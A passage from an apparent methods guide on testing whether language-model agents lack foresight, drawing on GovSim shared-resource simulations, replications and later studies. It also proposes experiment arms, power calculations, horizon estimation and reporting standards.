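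GPT-4o's low catch in the fishery is also hard to explain as a failure to foresee harm. Without the hint, its agents sustained the fish population all year but caught only 71 tons each, or about 6 tons a month. With the hint, which warned about overfishing, they caught 117 tons each, presumably because it also included how much they could safely take.

### Four tests of the models' abilities

Piatti and colleagues also gave each model four kinds of question, with 150 problems of each kind, and compared its scores with how long its groups survived. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in survival across models that a simple linear fit to the score explains.

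| Test | Fishery question | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | If each agent catches M tons, how many tons will there be next month? | 0.69 |
| Sustainable choice | How many tons would you catch this month? | 0.92 |
| Threshold, equal catches assumed | If all catch the same amount, how much can each take without shrinking the stock? | 0.76 |
| Threshold, no assumption given | How much can each take without shrinking the stock? | 0.82 |

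The highest R² is weak evidence about foresight, because the sustainable-choice question is almost the same as the decision in the game. The dynamics question most directly tests whether a model can predict the result of an action, and it has the lowest R². Stronger models also tend to do better at everything, so all four correlations could partly reflect general ability.

In the fishery, Llama-3-70B calculated the sustainable catch correctly every time when told to assume equal catches, and 76% of the time without that assumption. Yet it chose a sustainable catch only 4% of the time. The hint raised its survival from 1 month to 12, even though it gave the model a number it could usually work out when asked. The model may have needed a prompt to do the calculation, or a reason to expect that the others would stick to the same limit.

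Llama-3-70B was much worse at the dynamics question, with 16% correct in the fishery, 12% in the pollution version and 76% in the pasture. The hint helped it in the two versions where its predictions were poor and had no effect in the pasture, as we would expect if limited foresight were the problem. But Claude-3 Haiku showed nearly the opposite pattern. It gained 11 months from the hint in the fishery, where it answered 52% of the dynamics questions correctly, and 9.4 months in the pasture, where it answered 80% correctly. It gained only 1.2 months in the pollution version, where it answered 7% correctly.

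### Which explanations survive

The paper's abstract presents the inability to analyse long-term effects as a finding, but its conclusion says only that this "may" be the cause. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats the stronger claim, attributing most GovSim failures to an inability to reason about long-term consequences.

The hint can't support that version because it covers only one month ahead. It also omits how much the stock will shrink and how much the agent will lose as a result. A total catch of 51 tons would reduce the stock in a full lake to 98 tons, which hardly matters, while a catch of 96 tons would destroy the stock.

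The hint also describes what happens if everyone overfishes, rather than what follows from each of the agent's own options. It supplies a target number, which an agent can adopt without thinking about the future. All five agents receive the same number, so each has some reason to expect the others to use it, which could help them coordinate. The idea of everyone doing the same thing may also act as a moral cue.

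These objections don't rule out a narrower form of limited foresight. When choosing, many agents probably didn't work out how much they could take without shrinking the stock. But the results fit equally well with agents that could have worked this out and didn't, that couldn't rely on the others, or that follow whatever number they are given. A short-horizon preference is the weakest explanation, because the prompt set a long-term goal and an agent that ignores next month has no reason to respond to a warning about it.

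The agents' conversations support the coordination explanation to some extent. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for four of the better models, overuse rose by 22%. But survival fell by only about one month, a drop that could be due to chance. The first discussion also comes after the first catch, too late to help groups that empty the lake with that catch.

### The reproduction

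Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setting. They also wrote a version they describe as mathematically equivalent, in which housemates must remove rubbish before it makes the house unliveable. The table shows average survival in months.

| Model | Fishery, no hint | Fishery, hint | Rubbish, no hint |
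|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The paper's text doesn't match its tables for two of the smaller models. The text says that Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the hint and that Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted half the simulation. According to the tables, the 7B model improved from 1.0 to 7.7 months, with one of its three runs lasting the full year, and the 0.5B model barely improved.

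The main result held up. The strongest models didn't need the hint, many weaker ones did much better with it, and the weakest couldn't use it. Limited foresight would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency for models to adopt a suggested limit if they can understand it.

GPT-4o-mini seems to have made a more specific mistake. Without the hint, each of its agents ended every run with exactly 20 tons, so they apparently divided the whole lake by five and forgot to leave fish to breed. When Curvo and colleagues placed one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group lasted all 12 months without the hint. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first, then cut its catch after talking to the others. In one published conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposes a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agrees on the condition that everyone else does too.

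The rubbish results are hard to explain by a general inability to foresee consequences. Llama-2-13B lasted 12 months in the rubbish scenario but only 1 month in the fishing scenario. Curvo and colleagues suggest that agents treat losses differently from gains, and they note that some groups discussed taking turns, as people do with chores. A simpler possibility is that these models tend to name large numbers, which leads to overfishing in the fishing scenario but keeps the house clean in the rubbish scenario.

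### Agents told to care about the future

Later work tried to make agents more far-sighted without telling them any outcomes. In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) took statements from a psychological questionnaire that measures how much people think about the future. They either put the long-term statements in the agent's prompt, or used them to find a direction in the model's internal activity and pushed the activity in that direction while the model was choosing.

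In a game where two agents pick apples that regrow faster when more are left, agents told only to earn as much as possible stripped the trees early, while agents with the long-term statements in their prompts waited when apples ran low. In 20 runs of games modelled on GovSim, groups of Llama-3-70B agents given either treatment also made the resource last longer and earned more.

This is close to an instruction arm, so the agents may simply have adopted a more cautious aim. Results from the apple game suggest that caution was at least part of the reason. As the researchers pushed the internal activity harder, the apples lasted longer. Earnings didn't always rise, though, because agents left apples on the trees when it was safe to pick them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that agents can consider the future without making good strategic decisions.

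They also compared agents with and without general advice, partly aimed at preventing irreversible damage. The advice raised the group's reward by 31 and 44 points for the two models with long-term prompts, but changed it by only 8 and −1 for agents told to maximise their reward. At 5 points per apple, the larger gains amount to six to nine apples. The advice seems to have helped mainly agents that already had a reason to apply it, although it also included help with memory and valid moves.

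### Results with 2026 models

Newer models still have trouble with shared resources. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified fishery where each of five agents needs 7 tons a month to survive. When the agents could talk but not pass binding laws, only 52.5% of groups reached the end of the year without anyone starving, although the lake could easily support all five.

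Rehm's work also shows that a moral cue can strongly affect agents. In a version where the lake couldn't feed everyone, agents voted on a law that would remove one of them. With no added note, 34% accepted their own removal. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Explaining the lake's shortfall had little effect on votes to remove another agent. The agents may have understood the shortfall already, but the result makes it harder to assume that GovSim's hint worked only because of the information it gave.

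The best recent evidence for the coordination explanation comes from *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran all three GovSim versions with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without discussions or the hint. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, groups lasted an average of 26.5% of the 12 months, or about three months. When the prompt told agents to work out whether they were competing for the same resource and, if so, how to divide it, groups lasted an average of 85.2%, or about ten months.

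The prompt contained no forecast, so the agents evidently didn't need to be told the future to do better. But better coordination may not explain the prompt's whole effect, since thinking about how to divide a resource could also lead an agent to work out how much is safe to take. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step about competition, survival fell to 58.1%. They report that the agents then divided the lake's full capacity, apparently the same mistake GPT-4o-mini made.

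Predicting the other agents' choices helped much less. Groups that did this lasted 32.2% of the time. Looking ahead led these agents to overfish because, as Yuan and colleagues explain, expecting others to harvest became a reason to harvest first.

Information about the present can matter too. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, falsely told agents in a competitive game that green energy would regenerate a shared environment. Agents depleted the environment more slowly when they could also see how much of it was left. GovSim's agents always know the current stock, so ignorance of it can't explain their failures.

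None of these experiments gave agents the delayed outcomes of each of their own options, and none used the strongest models of late 2026.

### Turning the fishery into a test of foresight

To test foresight, the experimenter should first remove uncertainty about what the other agents will do. Four scripted partners could each try to catch 10 tons every month, and the experimenter would state this in the prompt in every arm. The agent under test chooses to catch either 30 or 10 tons in the first month, then catches 10 tons a month for as long as the fish last.

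If the agent takes 30 tons, the lake's stock falls to 60 tons in month 2 and 20 in month 3, when the five boats share what is left and the fishery collapses. The agent can't prevent this even if it stops fishing in month 2, because its partners keep fishing.

| Option | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Months 5 to 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 30 first | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
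| Catch 10 first | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 each | 120 |

An agent with h = 3 counts only the first four months, so it compares 44 with 40 and takes 30 tons. A patient agent that looks at least one month further ahead takes 10. An agent with unlimited lookahead and γ = 0.8 also takes 10, by 46.6 to 40.6, and would switch to 30 only if γ were below about 0.76. Unlike the original game, this version gives a selfish agent with good foresight a clear reason to take less.

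The following arms would separate the parts of GovSim's hint. All of them keep the goal of long-term income.

| Arm | Added text | What a shift to 10 tons would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original hint | If everyone catches more than 10 tons, the stock will shrink next month. | Any of the explanations above |
| Number only | Fishermen on this lake usually catch 10 tons a month. | The agent adopts a number it is given |
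| Moral question | Before you choose, ask what would happen if everyone did the same. | A moral cue or a reminder to look ahead is enough |
| Next month only | If you catch 30 tons now, the lake will hold 60 next month. If you catch 10, it will hold 100. | The agent needed to know only the next month's stock |
| Supplied | Catch 30 first: 30 in month 1, 10 in month 2, 4 in month 3, then nothing. Catch 10 first: 10 in each of months 1 to 12. | The agent didn't know what it would earn later |

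If the agent keeps taking 30 tons in every arm except the last, limited foresight is a good explanation. If the number alone has as much effect as the full list, the experimenter has no evidence that the list's information about later months mattered.

The experimenter should also run a second lake that refills to 100 tons every month whatever the agents catch. Taking 30 tons first is then better because it doesn't reduce later catches. An agent that uses the supplied consequences should take 30 tons in this lake and 10 in the original, while one that follows a moral cue or a familiar limit will probably take 10 in both.

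Copies of the model can then replace the scripted partners. In half of these groups, agents commit to their catches in turn, so the consequences supplied to each agent can account for the catches already committed. In the other half, all five choose at once, and the message has to state what each option yields for several possible catches by the others. If agents hold back with scripted partners or partners who have already committed, but overfish when everyone chooses at once, they can use information about the future but still have trouble relying on one another.

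## Running the experiment and reading the results

A complete foresight test has eight steps. The order matters, because doing some of them late would bias the result.

1. Choose scenarios in which a quick gain competes with a larger later one. The prompt should contain the rules an agent needs to work out the later gain, but no deadline or phrase such as "in the long run" that settles how far ahead it should look.
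2. Compute each option's outcomes under a stated continuation policy. Drop scenarios where the margin of error leaves the better option in doubt.
3. Fix the text of every arm, the comprehension questions, the main comparison and the rules for excluding answers.
4. Ask separate copies of the agent what they expect each option to yield, before any copy sees the supplied consequences.
5. Give every scenario to fresh copies of the agent in every arm, and run the arms in random order. If all the baseline runs came first, a change to the model in the meantime could look like an effect of the information.
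6. In copies of the supplied conversations, ask the comprehension questions and ask again for a forecast.
7. Compare the supplied arm with the placebo arm.
8. Where the agent passed the checks but kept the short-term option, repeat the decision with a stated objective, and ask other copies to advise someone who has that objective.

The third step is a form of preregistration, which means committing to a method before collecting data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this best practice. It also recommends small trial runs and warns against adjusting prompts on the same items used for the final result.

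That guide covers tests of capability but not of how a model tends to behave, so an experimenter has to adapt it. A capability tester may rewrite a prompt until the model does as well as it can. In this experiment, the experimenter should adjust the wording of the supplied consequences until the agent passes the comprehension checks, using separate scenarios and ignoring which option it chooses. Rewriting the consequences until the agent chose the long-term option would create the effect the experimenter wanted to measure.

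### An invented data set

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter gives an agent 200 independent scenarios, once in each of three arms.

| Arm | Chose the long-term option | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 of 200 | 35% |
| Placebo | 86 of 200 | 43% |
| Supplied | 118 of 200 | 59% |

The raw effect is 24 percentage points. The placebo text alone moved choices by 8 points, which leaves 16 for the information. The agent passed the comprehension check in 80% of the cases where it was given the information. If the information had no effect in the other 20%, its effect in the cases where the agent passed was 16/0.8 = 20 points.

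The number of scenarios determines whether an effect of this size will stand out from chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If the true shares in two arms are p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

scenarios. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, includes a calculation of this type. The table applies the formula to the invented data and gives a 95% confidence interval for each difference.

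| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval with 200 scenarios | Scenarios needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied and baseline | 24 points | 15 to 33 | 64 |
| Supplied and placebo | 16 points | 6 to 26 | 150 |
| Placebo and baseline | 8 points | −2 to 18 | 580 |

An experimenter who chose the number of scenarios based on the raw effect would run 64 and have only a 45% chance of detecting the 16-point effect. Even 200 scenarios are too few to show whether the placebo text had any effect. This matters little because the main comparison, between the supplied and placebo arms, doesn't require a separate estimate of the placebo effect.

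These intervals treat the arms as if they contained different scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the differences on each item when both sets of answers cover the same items. Suppose the agent chose the long-term option in both arms in 72 scenarios, in neither arm in 68, only in the supplied arm in 46 and only in the placebo arm in 14. The difference is still (46 − 14)/200 = 16 points. Its variance per scenario is

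(46 + 14)/200 − 0.16² = 0.274

compared with 0.487 when the arms are treated as separate. The interval narrows to between 9 and 23 points, and about 85 scenarios would have been enough. But the experimenter can't know beforehand how closely the arms will agree, so 150 is a safer number to plan for.

Extra arms create more chances of a false finding. Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and at a 5% risk each, at least one false difference is fairly likely. *evalci* can apply Holm's correction to all 15, which requires the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) to be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on. Naming the supplied and placebo arms as the main comparison in advance keeps the experimenter from choosing whichever difference looks best.

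*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this three-arm design with two language models as judges, which received no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one. GPT-4o was right 36.7% of the time with no explanation, 40.0% with the placebo and 43.3% with the real explanation, so half of the apparent gain also appeared with the placebo. Across both models, the rates were 45.0%, 45.8% and 47.9%, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The analysis grouped the 600 answers by the 60 cases they concerned, because answers about the same case are not independent.

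### Why repeated runs are not new scenarios

Running ten scenarios 15 times each also produces 150 answers, but the experimenter learns much less from them about the agent's general behaviour. If the agent always takes the short-term option in a scenario about pensions, the fifteenth run adds nothing to what the experimenter learned from the first few.

The loss depends on the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between scenarios. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same scenario. With R runs of each scenario, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

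1 + (R − 1)ρ

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times per prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and the median ρ was 0.744. At that value, running ten scenarios 15 times each gives about as much information as 13 independent answers (150/11.4). For claims about new problems, counting every run as a separate problem made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been.

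Repeats are more useful when the agent is less consistent. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, differences between scenarios explained at most 31% of the variation. With ρ = 0.31, the same 150 answers are worth 28 independent ones. Repeats can narrow an interval by at most 1 − √ρ, which is 44% here and 14% at Zhou and colleagues' median ρ. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to measure ρ, then spending most of the remaining budget on new problems. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting ρ next to the main result.

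Close variants of one scenario create the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage tripled when he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage. Fifty versions of a pension scenario with different names and amounts may provide little more evidence than one scenario, so the experimenter should analyse them as a group.

Repeated runs of the same scenarios are enough if the claim is only about those scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which need different uncertainty intervals. An experimenter who says that an agent "has limited foresight in coding work" is making a claim about the wider population.

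*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes how the wording of a prompt adds variation to the results. If the experimenter uses several wordings, a mixed model can separately estimate the variation from scenarios, wordings and repeated runs. Every wording must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring, or the wordings may measure different things.

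Miller advises against removing random variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Suppose the information raises the chance of a long-term choice from 45% to 55% in every scenario. At zero temperature, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it would go from never choosing the long-term option to always choosing it, and a 10-point effect would look like a 100-point one.

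### Revealing consequences up to a chosen step

Comparing the arms can show that an agent lacked foresight, but not how far ahead it looks. To estimate its horizon, the experimenter can reveal consequences only up to step d, then raise d until the agent's choices change.

In *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences*, Ariani, Kordjazi and colleagues (2021) used this method on people. Fourteen volunteers typed random sequences of 14 digits as fast as they could, while the screen showed a limited number of digits at a time. They typed faster as more digits became visible, but the benefit levelled off at three or four. A curve fitted to each person's times gave an average horizon of 3.58 digits. In a separate check, people could read at least six digits to the right of the one they were looking at, so eyesight didn't explain the limit.

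The volunteers could learn the next digits only from the screen, but an AI agent may work out some later steps itself, so d measures something different for the agent. Suppose option B's payment of 12 arrives at step five and the experimenter reveals the payments up to step d. A patient agent that computes one step ahead and one that computes four steps ahead both choose option A until d reaches five, then switch to B. The experimenter can't infer how far either agent can plan from the switch, because its timing depends on when the payment arrives.

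One solution is to describe the whole situation the agent would be in at step d, so it can continue the calculation from there. If the payment of 12 arrives at step ten and a patient agent switches when d reaches seven, it worked out the last three steps itself, so h = 10 − 7 = 3. An agent that gives no weight to anything after step three never switches. Neither does an agent with γ = 0.8, because it values that payment at only 1.3.

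To estimate h and γ together, the experimenter varies the delay and the size of B's late payoff, with and without the full list of consequences. This table shows how large the late payoff has to be before each agent switches to B.

| Delay and arm | Limited foresight only: h = 3, γ = 1 | Discounting only: unlimited h, γ = 0.8 | Both: h = 3, γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step, either arm | 6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
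| 3 steps, either arm | 6 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| 5 steps, baseline | Never switches | 18.3 | Never switches |
| 5 steps, supplied | 6 | 18.3 | 13.5 |
| 10 steps, baseline | Never switches | 55.9 | Never switches |
| 10 steps, supplied | 6 | 55.9 | 30.5 |

These payoffs can be plotted against delay, with one line for each arm. If the agent has only limited foresight, the supplied line is flat at 6. The baseline line matches it up to step three and then ends, because beyond that delay no payoff is large enough to change the choice. If the agent only discounts, the two lines coincide at every delay and rise by 25% per step. If both causes are present, the lines coincide and rise by about 18% per step until step three, where the baseline line ends and the supplied line continues.

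The point where the baseline line ends gives h, and the steepness of the supplied line gives γ. For the agent with both causes, the payoff needed rises from 9.8 at step three to 13.5 at step five, so γ = √(9.8/13.5) = 0.85.

Real choices are noisier, so the experimenter needs a formula for the probability of choosing B. If B's late payoff is x and arrives after D steps, B's advantage over A is

Δ = 4 + k × x × γᴰ − 10

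where k is 1 if the agent knows about the payoff and 0 if it doesn't. It knows if D is no greater than h, or if the experimenter has told it. The probability of choosing B is then

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β sets how closely the agent's choices follow the scores. The experimenter looks for the values of h, γ and β that make the observed choices most likely. An agent that ignores late payoffs in some fixed share of decisions would need a further parameter for that share.

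Fixing one of these numbers in advance can distort the estimate of another. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* models players of a ten-round game as planning zero, two or seven steps ahead, with the discount factor set to 1. If an experimenter assumed a discount factor of 1 in the A/B example and always used a late payoff of 12, an agent with unlimited lookahead and a discount factor of 0.8 would appear to have a horizon of three steps.

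The experimenter should also fit a hyperbolic discount curve, because the shape of the curve matters. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that in some environments, two different sets of rewards lead to the same behaviour under one discount curve and different behaviour under another. This makes it harder to infer rewards and discount factors together from behaviour alone. One of the two algorithms in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) isn't guaranteed to find the true rewards or discount factors. A foresight test avoids much of this difficulty because the experimenter sets the payoffs, although the agent may still care about something else, such as avoiding dull work.

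An estimated horizon applies to the kind of task that produced it. Ariani and colleagues' volunteers planned further ahead after five days of practice. In *Future movement plans interact in sequential arm movements*, people reaching for targets saved at least 206 milliseconds per reach when they could see a second target. Seeing a third saved only 16 milliseconds more, and only when the required pause at each target was very short. An agent may likewise look three steps ahead in an investment game and ten in a coding task.

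### From result patterns to conclusions

The most likely explanation of a result depends on the control arms, the comprehension checks and the agent's forecasts.

| Result | Most likely conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Choices shift with supplied consequences but not with placebo text, and forecasts change too | Limited foresight | Estimate the horizon |
| Placebo text shifts choices as much as supplied consequences do | The wording or a perceived hint caused the shift | Rewrite both texts and repeat |
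| An instruction to consider the long term shifts choices, and forecasts become correct | The agent can look ahead but needs a reminder | Test a standing reminder on new tasks |
| Choices shift toward false consequences, even where the agent had forecast correctly | The agent follows statements that contradict what it knew | Ask for new forecasts to see whether it believed them |
| Choices shift only where the agent had no forecast of its own | Limited foresight in those cases, and probably disbelief where the message contradicted a forecast | Repeat in an invented environment |
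| No shift, and the agent fails the checks | Nothing about foresight | Simplify the format |
| No shift, checks passed, but forecasts don't change | The agent doesn't believe the consequences | Let it verify some practice forecasts |
| No shift, checks passed and forecasts correct, but the agent switches when given a long-term objective | Short-horizon preference, or an assumption that the task called for a quick result | Vary the delay and payoff |
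| The same, but the agent keeps the short-term option even with the objective | Failure to use the information | Compare its choice with its advice to someone else |

One data set can contain several of these patterns. In the invented example, the agent kept the short-term option in 82 of the 200 supplied decisions. Suppose it failed the comprehension check in 23 of these, and passed it in another 15 but still didn't forecast the later payoff. That leaves 44 decisions to follow up.

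The experimenter runs each of the 44 decisions twice more, once with the same text and once with a long-term objective added. The agent chooses the long-term option in 6 of the unchanged repeats and 30 of the runs with the objective, so the objective accounts for about 24 of the 30 switches. The experimenter selected these scenarios because the agent first chose the short-term option, so an agent whose choices vary from run to run will switch in some of them even when the text stays the same. For the same reason, the experimenter shouldn't use the same trial run both to select scenarios where the agent chose the short-term option and as the baseline.

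The 24 switches suggest that the agent preferred early gains or assumed the task called for them. In 14 decisions, the agent kept the short-term option despite the objective, which suggests it failed to use the information. These are single runs of a few scenarios, so they can guide further tests but can't establish why the agent made any one decision.

### What to report

Other researchers need enough detail to repeat the test and to judge whether something other than foresight could explain the result.

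| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version and dates of the runs |
| Settings | Reasoning level, token limits, temperature and any seed |
| Prompts | Full text of every arm, system instructions, comprehension questions and forecast questions |
| Consequences | How the experimenter computed them, the continuation policy, the number of rollouts and when they ended |
| Scenarios | Number of independent scenarios, variants of each, runs per variant and method of selection |
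| Exclusions | Every scenario or answer removed, with the reason and the arm |
| Results | The share in each arm, raw and adjusted effects, confidence intervals and check pass rates |

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) warns that a general model name such as "gpt-4o" can refer to different versions over time, and recommends dated identifiers. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used a service that offers no fixed versions, so it reports the model name and date of access. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends recording the system fingerprint, a code the provider returns with an answer, or a checksum if the researchers run the model themselves.

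The token limit can affect the arms unequally, because hidden reasoning counts toward it on some models. If the supplied consequences make an agent reason for longer, more of its answers in that arm may be cut off before it states a choice. Removing only those answers would leave a different mix of scenarios in each arm, so an experimenter can drop an affected scenario from every arm. Zhou and colleagues similarly dropped a problem for all 16 models when five requests to one model returned nothing.

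The rest of the report can follow the example of *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026). It goes through the 14 core items of GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, and states what the researchers did or left out for each one. For example, it states that no conversation history carried over between requests, which a report on a foresight test should also do. GUIDE-LLM is for behavioural science studies that use language models, so a report on a foresight test should also state the continuation policy and the method for computing consequences.

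The International Network recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs and reporting any case where the model wrote that it was being tested, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output.

The report should also separate what the agent did from what the experimenter infers about its abilities, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends. In the invented example, the experimenter observed that the agent chose the long-term option in 59% of scenarios with supplied consequences and 43% with placebo text. The conclusion that the agent had limited foresight is an inference that depends on the checks, the forecasts and the assumption that both texts were equally suggestive.
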